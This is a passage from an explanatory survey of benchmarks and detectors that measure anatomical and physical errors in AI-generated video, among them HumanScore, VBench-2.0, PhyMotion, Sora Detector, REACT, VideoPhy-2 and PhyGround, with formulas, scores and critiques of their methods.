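The researchers set their thresholds using 100 laboratory recordings of 17 people, made by motion capture, which tracks markers on the body. These recordings scored 99.77 on average, which confirms that the thresholds don't penalise these normal movements, but this isn't an independent test because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same recordings. The average also covers only the skeleton-based measures, so it leaves out extra limbs and self-collision.

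The score of 96.2 for real videos is more informative. The researchers found one online video for each of the 51 movements and scored it with the thresholds already fixed. The real videos still scored higher overall than those from every model, though the researchers didn't match them to the gentle and intense prompts.

Some models equalled or passed real videos on individual measures. Kling scored 90.3 for self-collision, compared with 89.1 for real videos. For bone length, real videos scored 92.0 and six models scored higher, the highest being HunyuanVideo 1.5 at 94.9. Real bones don't change length during a video, so most of the 8-point shortfall in the real videos' score must be measurement error. The bone-length score can identify a poor model, such as CogVideoX-5B at 59.1, but can't show that the best models are as realistic as real footage.

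Some checks suggest that measurement error doesn't determine the broad ranking. When the researchers replaced the body-fitting programs or changed the tolerances, no model moved by more than one place. Adding noise to the skeletons from real videos lowered those videos' score from 96.2 to 94.4 at worst, still above Seedance's. But these checks can't reveal errors that all the programs share, such as fitting a normal body to a distorted picture.

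The joint and speed limits describe typical adults, so an accurate video of a contortionist may exceed them, and contortion is one of the 51 movements. The ranking also doesn't cover two people shaking hands or a person half hidden by a table, because every clip is meant to show one unobstructed person.

### Detectors for bodies, hands and faces

A simpler approach is to train a program to recognise malformed people directly. For *VBench-2.0*, the successor to VBench, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained three detectors on about 80,000 images of bodies, 30,000 of hands and 40,000 of faces. The images came from roughly 1,000 real videos, 1,000 generated ones and an existing collection of malformed figures. People labelled the images from the generated videos.

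For each frame of a clip, one program finds every person and then their hands and faces. If any of the three detectors reports an anomaly, that appearance of the person counts as abnormal. The score is

normal appearances / (normal + abnormal appearances)

A single person with a deformed hand in 12 of 120 frames would therefore score 90%. Unlike *HumanScore*, this method checks for the wrong number of fingers.

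Zheng and colleagues also measured whether people kept their identity and clothes. For identity, they compared the face in each frame with the face in the first. For clothes, a model judge had to confirm that the clip showed only one person, that the person stayed the same and that the colour and texture of the clothes did too. The results, from March 2025, cover four models of that time, which received text prompts:

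| Model | Anatomy | Identity | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 88.6% | 75.7% | 83.0% |
| Kling 1.6 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 91.8% |
| Sora | 86.5% | 78.6% | 98.2% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 59.7% | 69.5% | 87.2% |

The top three anatomy scores are too close to rank with confidence. The detectors were trained partly on images from HunyuanVideo and the CogVideo family, so they may be better at detecting those models' faults than Kling's or Sora's. CogVideoX's poor result is more convincing because a related version also came last for anatomy in *HumanScore*, which used a different detector.

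These anatomy detectors process each frame separately, so they can miss errors of movement, such as the swapped legs in Sora's Tokyo clip. *VBench-2.0* separately tests for actions without their proper effect, such as a person moving their legs without going forward or biting food that stays whole. The four models scored only 34–39% on this test, but the scores also cover actions such as cutting, so they don't give a separate rate for walking.

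### Feet on the ground and forces

A body can have normal anatomy and smooth joints and still hang in the air. While both feet are off the ground, the body's centre of mass obeys the same law as a falling ball. If a jumper takes off and lands in the same posture after a time T, the rise is

h = gT²/8

A jump that lasts half a second rises 31 cm, but one that lasts a full second rises 1.2 m, far more than most people can jump. A dancer who stays in the air for a second after a small hop is floating, unless the clip is in slow motion.

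*HumanScore* tried to measure ground contact, forces and balance, but dropped all three. It found few genuine foot-contact errors, and the results depended heavily on uncertain depth estimates. A single camera doesn't show how a person's weight is divided between the feet, so estimates of joint forces were unstable. The balance test penalised running and jumping, in which people are supposed to be off balance.

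*PhyMotion* (2026), a study from the University of North Carolina and four other institutions published in May, nevertheless scores all three. Its researchers used GVHMR to recover a body from each clip and transferred the motion to a human figure in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They gave each clip three scores:

- a kinematic score for joint speeds, joint limits and body parts that intersect;
- a contact score for feet that slide, float or sink into the floor, and for balance;
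- a dynamic score for the forces and effort that the motion would require.

The force on the ground comes from Newton's second law. If the body's centre of mass accelerates upwards at a, the vertical force is

F = m(g + a)

with m set to 70 kg for everyone. A frame breaks the limit if F exceeds three times the body's weight, which happens when a is more than 2g. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, the estimated effort in each joint is also an acceleration multiplied by a constant. The dynamic score can therefore detect violent jerks, but it doesn't measure forces independently of the visible movement.

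The contact score also penalises correct jumps, because any frame in which neither foot touches the ground receives the full balance penalty. The other team abandoned its balance test because of this problem.

The scores still matched human preferences better than the alternatives did. Six annotators compared 1,200 pairs of clips from six open models, including three versions of Wan, for body structure, balance and natural movement. *PhyMotion* scored the preferred clip higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50–66% for most existing measures. Its rank correlation with the judgments was 0.38, against 0.26 for the anatomy score from *VBench-2.0*, which still leaves much of what people preferred unexplained.

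The researchers then used the average of the three scores to train Causal Forcing, a fast model based on Wan with 1.3 billion parameters. The model generated clips from descriptions of human actions, and training favoured those with higher scores. Its Elo rating from human comparisons rose from 1553 to 1621, which means people would prefer the new version about 60% of the time. The much larger Wan2.2 14B was rated slightly lower, at 1604, but the ratings are too uncertain to show clearly which model is better.

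A model can also score better by generating less movement, since a person who stands still breaks few limits. To test for this, three annotators rated the pace of 500 clips. Overly fast or jittery motion fell from 10% to 4%, but overly slow motion rose from 3% to 8%. A judge model rated the requested action as fully carried out in 21.5% of clips, up from 13.9%, so the video model wasn't simply avoiding difficult actions. However, the researchers found individual clips in which it had suppressed or simplified them.

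### How often bodies are badly distorted

The same study gives one of the few estimates of how many clips contain a malformed person. Its researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check 3,000 randomly chosen generated clips, and the model flagged severe anatomical distortion in 2.7% of them. No person checked the whole sample, and the figure excludes milder faults and errors of movement.

*PhyMotion* also tested whether its scores could detect severely distorted bodies, since GVHMR might turn a distorted figure into a normal one and hide the fault. Three people agreed that 50 clips were severely distorted and 50 were clean. If one clip is drawn at random from each group, the overall *PhyMotion* score has a 91.3% chance of ranking the clean clip higher, compared with 87.5% for the anatomy score from VBench-2.0. Severe distortions evidently leave traces in the recovered motion, such as implausible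 joint movements.

A detector that does well on a test set with equal numbers of distorted and clean clips can still raise many false alarms when distortion is rare. In the sample of 3,000, a detector that catches 80% of distorted clips and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would flag about 65 distorted clips and 292 clean ones.

### The wrong dance or an impossible body

Journalists found visible faults much more often when they asked for dancing. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (21 January 2026) describes a test that the news organisation ran with its parent, CalMatters. The reporters wrote nine prompts for dances ranging from the Macarena and TikTok routines to Mexican folklórico and the bird dance of the Cahuilla people of California. They ran each prompt once on Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3, without a starting image. Every prompt asked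 for one dancer, so that a failure wouldn't simply reflect the difficulty of generating a group.

One reviewer, with help from a second when needed, marked each of the 36 clips as a pass or fail on six questions. Four of the questions were whether the person danced at all, whether they performed the requested dance, whether their body's appearance stayed the same, and whether their movements were realistic for a human. The other two covered the setting and the camera. Dancers who knew the cultural dances checked the clips of those dances, and the reporters compared the pop-culture dances with YouTube videos.

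The person danced in 35 of the 36 clips. The other clip, from Kling, showed only the lower half of a figure doing side lunges. No clip showed the requested dance, even when the prompt described the steps in detail.

A clip that omits the requested dance has a prompt adherence error, not a physical one. Choreographer Emma Andre called Veo's clip of a modern dance exercise "staggeringly lifelike", although it didn't contain the movement in the prompt.

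Eleven of the 36 clips (31%) had faults in the body's movement or appearance. Heads turned on a different axis from the body, and limbs melted and re-formed. The 11 also include clips with sudden changes of clothes or hair, so fewer may have shown an impossible body. Because the sample is small, the true rate of all these faults could plausibly be from roughly 18% to 47%.

This doesn't contradict the 2.7% from *PhyMotion*, which used Gemini to detect severe distortion across a broader range of actions. The reporters asked for difficult movements and counted any noticeable inconsistency.

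The Markup's *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026), the article that accompanied the test, gives examples from the dancers who watched the clips. Andre noticed a head that was briefly on backwards, which is an impossible pose, and a ballet dancer who bounced onto the tips of their toes in soft shoes. The second is a mistake in ballet because the move belongs in hard-toed shoes, but it doesn't by itself break a physical law.

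Folklórico teacher Nadia Arambula had to pause the videos to notice a head turning without the shoulders following and part of a dress briefly disappearing. Arambula might have missed these faults while scrolling through social media. The reporters had found more impossible limb movements in similar tests in late 2024, so the faults had become rarer and harder to see.

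## Static and dynamic errors

A static error, such as a hand with six fingers, is visible in a single frame. A dynamic error involves change between frames, so every frame can look normal on its own, as when a man walks behind a post and never reappears. Pausing a clip therefore makes some static errors easier to see but can hide dynamic ones.

*Sora Detector* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to state this division explicitly. It also describes a program for finding both kinds of error. The paper came out in May 2024, three months after OpenAI announced Sora.

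### Three definitions

Chu and colleagues call every fault a "hallucination", the usual word in AI research for content that a model makes up. They define three kinds:

- A prompt consistency hallucination is a mismatch between the video and the prompt, in other words a failure of prompt adherence.
- A static hallucination is an unrealistic, inconsistent or out-of-place object, texture or scene within a frame.
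- A dynamic hallucination is an unrealistic, erratic or discontinuous movement or change between one frame and a later one.

The definition of a static hallucination is loose because it involves comparing a frame with the context of the whole video. In one of the paper's examples, a person floats in mid-air in one frame, although a summary of the video mentions someone sitting on a chair. Without this context, the person might be jumping.

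### The eighteen types

The paper lists nine types of static error and nine of dynamic error. In the tables below, the examples with the chair, the wolf pups, the basketball, the spilt drink and the candles come from the team's reports on six Sora clips. The others are illustrations.

| Static type | Example |
|---|---|
| **Shape** | |
| Impossible object structure | A bicycle frame stops short of the front wheel |
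| Impossible body structure | A wolf pup has a misshapen body |
| **Light and optics** | |
| Wrong lighting, shadow or material | A hard plastic chair looks fluid |
| Wrong physical phenomenon, such as reflection | A mirror shows a lamp that isn't in the room |
| Wrong perspective or depth of field | One of two trees at the same distance is out of focus |
| Motion blur that doesn't fit the motion | A parked car has a streak behind it |
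| **Picture and scene** | |
| Unnatural colours | Faces look green in ordinary daylight |
| Uneven picture quality | A sharp head sits on a coarse, blocky body |
| Objects that don't belong together | A street lamp stands in a bath |

| Dynamic type | Example |
|---|---|
| **Solidity** | |
| Clipping | A basketball overlaps the hoop |
| Penetration | A drink leaves the glass through its base |
| Fusion | Two people merge as they hug |
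| **Existence and form** | |
| Appearance or disappearance | Wolf pups come and go |
| Transformation | A brick turns into a puddle |
| **Movement and cause** | |
| Implausible motion | A chair floats with nothing holding it |
| Missing or unwarranted interaction | Candles stay lit when a woman blows on them |
| Wrong order of events | A window breaks before the ball reaches it |
| Other | Any other breach of physics or logic |

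Some of these errors are not physical. Unnatural colours and uneven quality are faults in the image, and a street lamp in a bath is odd but physically possible. An error can also belong to more than one type. A ball that passes through a hoop's rim also overlaps it, so this counts as both clipping and penetration.

### How Sora Detector works

The program first takes one frame in every five and chooses a few of these as key frames. A neural network converts each frame into a list of numbers describing its content, so that similar frames have similar numbers. If dᵢⱼ is the difference between frames i and j, and d₀ is a fixed cut-off distance, one version of the method gives frame i a density of

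ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−(dᵢⱼ/d₀)²)

A frame has a high density, ρᵢ, if many other frames closely match it. The program finds δᵢ, the distance from frame i to the nearest frame with a higher density, and keeps the frames with the largest values of ρᵢδᵢ. This favours frames that are typical of one moment but unlike the frames chosen for other moments. Where the picture changes a lot between key frames, the program adds "detail frames" from between them.

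Chu and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, for the remaining steps. It lists the objects in each frame and how they relate, in entries such as "person, sitting on, chair". These entries form a knowledge graph, with objects as points and relations as links. A second graph records how objects and relations change around each key frame and across the whole clip.

GPT-4 also writes a summary of the video and compares it with the prompt. It then uses the frames, the graphs and the summary to look for contradictions, and scores each type of error from 0 to 10. The clip's overall score is

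100 − 2C − 4S − 4D

where C is the mismatch with the prompt, and S and D are the static and dynamic scores. Each key frame's errors count in proportion to its share of the clip's length.

In Sora's eight-second clip of a spilt drink, the program found that the glass stood up by itself, that liquid came out of its base and that it later fell from the air to the table. It also considered the edges of an ice cube too sharp. The scores were C = 7, S = 1.73 and D = 5.87, so the total was

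100 − 14 − 6.92 − 23.48 = 55.6

The program missed another static error that people had marked in the clip. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the choice of key frame, which didn't contain enough information to show the error.

The other reports show problems with the score. A 20-second clip of a man running the wrong way on a treadmill had only one key frame, so its single error counted for the whole clip, which scored 56. The clip with the floating, fluid-looking chair had five key frames and scored slightly higher, at 58.5. The birthday clip lost 12 points for not matching the prompt, mainly because GPT-4's summary of the clip was less detailed than the prompt.

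The basketball report also counts a requested event as an error. The prompt asked for a ball that goes through a hoop and explodes, but GPT-4 gave the ball bursting into flames the maximum score of 10. Flagging the extra basketball that appeared near the hoop was more justified, because the prompt hadn't asked for it.

### Results on T2VHaluBench

To test the program, Chu and colleagues built T2VHaluBench, a set of 50 videos from Runway's Gen-2, each at least eight seconds long. They used ChatGPT to rework the prompts to provoke errors, and people labelled the results. Forty-six of the videos contained errors. The average was 3.02 errors per video, 1.08 static and 1.94 dynamic. The set also includes nine Sora videos, seven of them with errors.

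The paper reports 98% precision for deciding whether a video contained any error, only six percentage points above the 92% that a program would have scored by flagging all 50 Gen-2 videos.

Naming the type of error was much harder. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of reported errors that are correct) with recall R (the share of real errors that the program finds):

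F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Version of the program | Static F1 (%) | Dynamic F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| Without the graphs of single frames | 19.8 | 45.8 |
| Without the graphs of changes | 42.1 | 6.0 |
| Without either | 18.7 | 3.3 |

Removing the graphs of single frames worsened only the static score, while removing the graphs of changes worsened almost only the dynamic score. The test was small, with fifty videos from one model, but the results support the idea that the two kinds of error need different evidence.

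Each video cost about $1.28 to check, because a clip with m key frames needed 4m + 2 calls to GPT-4 at eight cents each.

### What replaced the method

Most later detectors are single models trained on faults marked by people. Such data were scarce at first, and *ViBe* (November 2024) described the lack of a large human-annotated dataset as a major limitation. *BrokenVideos* (2025) then supplied outlines of the faulty areas in each frame, and *GeneVA* (2025) collected crowd workers' descriptions of up to five faults per video.

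*Verus-Insight* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this type, made by training the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on 8,411 real and generated videos. For each video, the detector lists things to check, looks for evidence at particular times and places in the video, and then classifies it as real or generated. It does not need a separate knowledge graph.

An October 2026 test used 96 real and 96 generated videos, which people had checked frame by frame for faults. The F1 score for finding these faults was 27.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 23.5% for GPT-5.5, 16.0% for Verus-Insight and 7.6% for the model Verus-Insight was built on. On a second dataset, Verus-Insight had the highest score, 35.4%. These scores aren't comparable with those from T2VHaluBench, because a detector had to describe the particular fault and lost marks for reporting faults in real videos.

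About 41% of the faults lasted no more than a tenth of the clip, or roughly half a second in a typical five-second video. A program that relies on three or four key moments could easily miss them. Verus-Insight missed a plank that rose from the ground without anyone touching it, because it checked a chicken's anatomy and the shape of a barn instead. It still correctly identified the video as generated, based on another supposed fault.

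Kam, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ArtiFix*, built a much smaller model that outlines the area to repair. Because morphing and flicker are visible only in motion, they gave it both an image encoder and layers that compare frames. They also found that a dynamic error may have more than one location. If an object jumps across the picture, the repair has to cover both where it should be and where it turned up.

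### Judging one frame at a time

Other researchers have concentrated on static errors. In *Thinking with Frames*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called REACT to find "structural distortions", meaning objects that are misshapen or that intersect. They chose single frames partly because people can label them quickly. Existing models for judging video also sample only about two frames per second, so they can miss distortions in the frames between.

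The January 2026 paper has eight categories:

| Subject | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People and animals | Limb deformation | Fingers twist or fuse |
| | Extra limbs | A woman has a third arm |
| | Limb incompleteness | A hand lacks a finger |
| | Torso deformation | A head turns to an impossible angle |
| | Facial deformation | A face has no mouth |
| Other objects | Distortion and collapse | The front of a car caves in and blurs |
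| Several objects | Mesh penetration | A leg passes through a chair |
| Moving subjects | Motion blur | An arm leaves a trail |

Wang and colleagues built their training data from real videos of complex movements on social media. They turned the videos into prompts for models including Kling, Hailuo, Sora and Luma, and also gave some models a frame from the real video. They then paired frames from two models' clips of the same scene at the same moment, making about 15,000 pairs. A team of 34 specialists drew boxes around the distortions, labelled up to three types per frame and chose the better frame in each pair.

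REACT is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It first learned from 6,000 worked explanations, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote with the human labels in view. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the frame that people preferred and for naming the distortions. The reward for naming was

0.6 × correct labels − 0.2 × (wrong labels + missing labels)

To evaluate a whole video, REACT scores a first sample of frames, then takes a second sample around those with low scores. The video's score is the average over both samples.

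On 500 pairs of videos, REACT agreed with people's preferences 81.3% of the time, leaving out ties. The best existing judge, UnifiedReward, agreed 70.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.4%. A separate test used about 2,100 single frames:

| Model | Distorted frames found (%) | Normal frames wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REACT | 86.6 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9 | 28.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 48.5 | 14.1 |
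| MagicAssessor | 40.7 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.9 | 2.1 |

REACT detected far more distortions than the other models but also raised the most false alarms. The paper plays down the false alarms by reporting that 77.1% of the frames REACT classified as normal were normal. That figure doesn't fit the rest of the results. The other models' scores imply that about 84% of the test frames were distorted, and in that case the two percentages in REACT's row would give a figure of about 46%.

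REACT did much worse on two general tests of predicting which video people prefer. On one of them, it agreed with people's judgments of visual quality 53.8% of the time, little better than guessing, while a judge called VideoReward reached 74.6%, suggesting that people care about more than distorted frames. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that REACT can't recognise flashes or sudden disappearances, because doing so requires information from several frames.

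### Hard cases

A hand that has six fingers throughout a clip is a static error. If the hand has five fingers, then six, then five again, the change is a dynamic error, but the frames with six fingers are still wrong on their own. The change is stronger evidence of an error than the sixth finger, because some people are born with six fingers, but the number doesn't change during a video. *Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a purely dynamic error, in which two footballs become one and then two again, although either number would be normal.

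A glass that never fills as water pours into it can look right in every frame. Comparing neighbouring frames doesn't help much, because the level barely changes between them even in a correct pour. A detector has to compare frames a second or two apart. A knowledge graph could miss the error altogether, because if the entry is "water, pouring into, glass" at both times, the two graphs are identical.

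Motion blur is harder to classify as static or dynamic. Chu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both treat it as a fault of single frames, and a streak behind a parked car does look wrong in a still picture. But the correct length of a streak depends on speed. If a camera's shutter is open for half the time between frames, a ball that moves 40 cm from one frame to the next should leave a 20 cm streak. A viewer with only one frame can't tell whether the streak is the right length, because the frame doesn't show how far the ball moved.

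Wang and colleagues address this with a labelling rule. Annotators label blur as motion blur only if the subject is visibly moving, its outline is otherwise correct and the blur is confined to the moving edges. A blurred building counts as distortion and collapse. The rule makes labels more consistent, but it doesn't require annotators to check whether the blur matches the subject's speed.

Sora's chair shows that one program can apply the division between static and dynamic errors inconsistently. Sora Detector reported the chair's fluid look as a static error of material, but gave the chair a score of zero for "transformation", a dynamic error whose defining example is a solid turning into a fluid.

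Tang and colleagues sort faults into three broad groups: surface faults, structural faults, and faults that take information from several frames or common-sense reasoning to identify. A video can have several labels, and the researchers note that one visible failure may belong to more than one group. *Skyra* (2025) separates faults of picture quality from violations of physical or logical laws at its top level, rather than dividing errors by time.

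### What the division is useful for

The distinction is most useful for choosing a detector. Suppose a program gives each frame f a score s(f) and averages the results:

(s(f₁) + s(f₂) + … + s(fₙ)) / n

The average stays the same when the frames are reordered, so a video of a glass shattering gets the same score when it runs backwards and the pieces fly together. Better training can't fix this, because the program never uses the order of the frames.

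Conversely, a program that measures only motion would miss a six-fingered hand lying still on a table, because there is no abnormal motion to find. *HumanScore* offers some evidence that the two kinds of error do not always occur together in practice, since picture-quality scores closely followed its ranking of models for poses but not its ranking for movement.

Tang and colleagues point out that AI models used to analyse video often sample few frames and compress each one. Sparse sampling can hide the change in the number of footballs, and compression can hide a small static error, such as a paddle that passes through the side of a boat. In their test, models had to pick every correct type of fault from six options. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 9.8% of the videos, compared with 80.3% for human experts.

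The labels "static" and "dynamic" don't identify which physical rule a clip breaks. A glass that never fills, a ball that stops in mid-air and a man who vanishes behind a post break three different rules, but all are dynamic errors. Solidity errors can be static or dynamic. The paddle in the boat is a static error because it is visible in a single frame. If a ball is in front of a wall in one frame and behind it in the next, the error is dynamic, because each frame looks normal and only their order shows that the ball went through the wall.

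## Categories by matter, by physical law and by visible failure

Besides dividing errors into static and dynamic, researchers have sorted clips by the materials in the scene, by physical law and by what a viewer sees go wrong.

### Solids and fluids

*VIDEOPHY* (Bansal, Lin and colleagues, 2024) groups prompts by the states of matter that interact in them. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are from 2024 or earlier, but later benchmarks adopted much of its design.

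| Group | Prompts | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid and solid | 289 | A bottle topples off a table | A scrubber cleans a dirty dish |
| Solid and fluid | 291 | Water flows down a drain | A swimmer splashes in the sea |
| Fluid and fluid | 108 | Rain falls on a pond | Ink spreads in still water |

GPT-4 wrote the candidate prompts, and the researchers kept 688 that were clear and fitted their group. "Solid" includes sand and snow as well as rigid objects, and "fluid" includes thick liquids such as honey. Two computer graphics specialists marked each prompt's scene as easy or hard to simulate. Every model did worse on the hard prompts.

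Bansal and colleagues reserved half of the text prompts for testing and had twelve models make clips from them. Three annotators who had studied high-school physics judged, yes or no, whether each clip matched its prompt and whether it was physically plausible. The majority answer counted. CogVideoX-5B passed both checks in 39.6% of its clips, and no other model reached 20%.

The paper concludes that models have the most trouble with two solids. Averaging its results over the twelve models shows that physics is only part of the reason:

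| Group | Matched the prompt (%) | Physically plausible (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid and solid | 30 | 28 | 9 |
| Solid and fluid | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| Fluid and fluid | 52 | 38 | 22 |

Clips of two solids were only slightly less plausible than clips of a solid and a fluid, but they matched the prompt far less often. Two solids had the lowest plausibility of any group for six of the twelve models. Runway's Gen-2 had its highest plausibility score, 37.1%, on two solids, but matched only 8.9% of those prompts. Bansal and colleagues noticed that Gen-2 sometimes showed motionless objects with a slow camera movement, and such clips break few physical laws.

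Sorting by matter can help a developer choose which scenes to add to the training data, but it doesn't identify what went wrong, because the prompt determines the category before the model generates anything. A failed clip of liquid being poured into a glass counts as a solid-fluid failure whether the glass stays empty or a hand passes through it.

The annotators didn't record which law a clip broke, because this would have taken longer and cost more. The researchers described six common failures from examples but didn't count how often each occurred. These failures include changes in an object's volume, motion that changes without a force, and solids that bend when they shouldn't. In one CogVideoX-5B clip, toppling dominoes changed shape.

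### Counting broken laws

In *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) counted violations of physical laws. They started with 197 actions, of which 143 were sports and other physical activities and 54 ways of handling objects. A language model wrote 20 prompts for each action, and the researchers used 590 of these prompts to test seven video models with text alone.

They took the laws from the finished clip instead of the prompt, because a model may not show what the prompt describes. Buoyancy seems to be the relevant law for a prompt about a stone resting on the surface of a pool, but gravity matters more if the model shows the stone dropping from a height. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each generated clip and proposed three rules the clip should follow, each linked to a law. For a tennis clip, one rule might be that the ball follows a curved path under gravity.

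Three annotators then marked each rule as followed, broken or impossible to judge, and could add other violations. The violation score for a law is

rules broken / rules linked to the law

The score for each physical law is the percentage of rules about it that the clips break. Conservation of momentum and conservation of mass were among the worst, at about 40%. Reflection and buoyancy scored below 20%.

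These percentages depend on which rules the annotators received. Gemini couldn't propose a sensible rule about an event it had missed. Annotators could raise a score with their own additions, because they added only broken rules. If they added ten broken rules about gravity in the example above, the score would rise to 35/110, or about 32%.

The annotators also gave each clip two ratings from 1 to 5, the same two that the model judge in the pouring study later used. They rated the physics without seeing the prompt, and a clip passed if both average ratings rounded to at least 4.

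| Model | All prompts (%) | Hard subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 14B | 32.6 | 21.9 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosmos-Diffusion 7B | 24.1 | 10.9 |
| Sora | 23.3 | 5.3 |
| Luma Ray2 | 20.3 | 8.3 |
| HunyuanVideo 13B | 17.2 | 6.2 |
| VideoCrafter2 | 10.5 | 2.9 |

The hard subset contains 60 actions, such as throwing a discus, walking a tightrope and bending something until it breaks. Bansal and colleagues chose them because CogVideoX-5B had failed every test prompt for them, so the model's score of zero results from the selection. Sora made only 60 clips in total, and its 5.3% is consistent with one success in 19. The best result, Wan2.1's 22%, is more informative because its failures played no part in choosing the actions.

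### Levels of complexity

*PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) arranges physical topics in three levels. Fundamental prompts cover basic topics such as object motion, energy transfer and optics. Composite prompts involve several principles at once, as human movement does. Anti-physics prompts describe something impossible, like those in *Impossible Videos* and *BRITE*.

The benchmark has ten main categories, with five subcategories each and seven scenarios per subcategory. Every scenario has three wordings, which gives

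10 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 1,050 prompts

The shortest version of the prompt names only the event. Another adds the event's visible physical consequences without stating a law, and the longest adds details of the setting. Comparing the resulting videos can show whether a model fails because it can't predict a consequence or because it can't depict one.

For each prompt, the researchers listed the objects and event that should appear and the physical phenomena that should follow. A clip succeeded only if it met every requirement. They tested twelve models using only text prompts, and human raters judged the 12,600 clips. Pika 2.0 had the highest success rate, at 26.2%.

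A large drop from fundamental to composite prompts would suggest that a model has trouble combining principles, but it wouldn't show which principle failed. If a generated gymnast lands badly, the model may have got gravity, balance or the limits of a joint wrong. The overall rate also combines the ability to follow physical laws with the ability to break them on request, because a model succeeds on an anti-physics prompt by breaking a law.

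### Thirteen laws with separate scores

*PhyGround*, published in May 2026, scores 13 physical laws separately. It covers laws that people can check by eye in a short clip, without real footage for comparison. It leaves out heat because melting and boiling rarely finish in a few seconds, and electromagnetism because magnetic repulsion can look like a rebound.

| Group | Law | Prompts | What raters judged |
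|---|---|---|---|
| Solids | Gravity | 123 | Whether objects and liquids fall as they should |
| | Inertia | 55 | Whether motion changes only when a force acts |
| | Momentum | 123 | Whether objects leave a collision in plausible directions |
| | Impenetrability | 117 | Whether solids avoid passing through each other |
| | Collision | 162 | Whether the response fits the force of the impact |
| | Material | 113 | Whether objects behave like the material they appear to be |
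| Fluids | Buoyancy | 18 | Whether objects float or sink according to their density |
| | Displacement | 26 | Whether the level rises when someone adds liquid or an object |
| | Flow dynamics | 32 | Whether liquid spreads, runs and drains plausibly |
| | Boundary interaction | 32 | Whether liquid splashes, rebounds or splits at a surface |
| | Continuity | 28 | Whether liquid avoids appearing from or vanishing into nowhere |
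| Light | Reflection | 17 | Whether reflections match the scene |
| | Shadow | 30 | Whether shadows fit the objects and the light |

The benchmark has 250 prompts, 166 of them from *VideoPhy-2*. Each model received a first frame and text that stated the expected outcome. For example, the researchers extended a prompt about a ball rolling across a table to say that it reaches the edge and falls off. Stating the outcome makes the clips easier to score, because a model that leaves the ball on the table has clearly missed the event, but the test therefore doesn't measure whether a model can predict the outcome.

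Eight models generated 2,000 clips. The researchers recruited 459 raters at North American universities, who rated an average of about 13 clips each. They scored each clip from 1 to 5 on two to four physical laws, and on prompt adherence, the order of events and the persistence of objects. The researchers excluded 107 raters for reasons such as giving every question the same score, which left 352.

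### Why one score for fluids is not enough

The fluid laws need separate scores because a clip can obey some and break others. In a clip of a drink being poured, the stream may run smoothly into the glass, which is correct flow, and splash off the ice, which is correct boundary interaction, yet the level in the glass may not rise, which is a displacement error. In another clip, the stream may vanish before it reaches the glass, which is a continuity error.

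Generated videos of pouring often violate both displacement and continuity, but a video can violate either one alone. A stone that sinks into a full glass without raising the level violates displacement, even if no water disappears. When a puddle vanishes from a table, the video violates only continuity, because no water level should have risen.

Averaging can hide these differences. Suppose raters score one clip 5 for flow, 5 for boundary interaction, 2 for displacement and 1 for continuity, and another clip 3, 3, 3 and 4. Both average 3.25, even though the water in the first clip looks convincing but doesn't last, while the water in the second is mediocre throughout.

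The published results don't fully preserve the distinction. The researchers combined laws with fewer than 30 prompts, so displacement and continuity share one score, as do boundary interaction and buoyancy. The table shows three of the eight models and the average of all eight:

| Law or combined laws | Wan2.2 14B | Veo 3.1 | LTX-2 19B | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 3.23 | 3.21 | 2.55 | 2.81 |
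| Inertia | 3.23 | 3.32 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Momentum | 3.15 | 2.94 | 2.35 | 2.67 |
| Impenetrability | 3.49 | 3.30 | 2.45 | 2.97 |
| Collision | 3.13 | 2.99 | 2.42 | 2.68 |
| Material | 3.17 | 3.14 | 2.49 | 2.84 |
| Boundary interaction and buoyancy | 3.15 | 3.70 | 2.72 | 2.99 |
| Flow dynamics | 3.17 | 3.82 | 3.23 | 3.11 |
| Displacement and continuity | 3.21 | 3.51 | 3.23 | 3.16 |
| Reflection and shadow | 3.55 | 3.69 | 2.78 | 3.24 |

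Wan2.2 and Veo 3.1 tied for the best overall score, 3.28, but Veo's liquids flowed more convincingly and Wan's solid objects collided more plausibly. LTX-2 came last overall but scored slightly higher than Wan for flow. The overall ranking would therefore be of little help to a developer choosing a model for drinks advertisements.

Momentum was a weak point in both *PhyGround* and *VideoPhy-2*, but the two studies differ on mass. Conservation of mass was among the most frequently broken laws in *VideoPhy-2*, whereas in *PhyGround* displacement and continuity scored higher than any law about solids. Both results can be right, because *PhyGround*'s continuity score covers only liquids, while mass conservation applies to any object. In one HunyuanVideo clip from *VideoPhy-2*, for example, a broken wooden board appeared from nowhere.

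The law scores also partly reflect how well a clip follows its prompt. One prompt asked for a player to kick a ball against a fence, but LTX-2's clip showed neither a kick nor a bounce. Raters gave it 1 for momentum, collision, material and impenetrability. A missing event doesn't violate momentum, so a low score doesn't always mean that the clip shows something impossible.

The overall ranking of models is fairly reliable. When the researchers repeatedly split the 352 raters into two random halves, the halves ranked the models in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. Scores for individual laws about fluids and light are based on far fewer clips.

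### Eight kinds of visible failure

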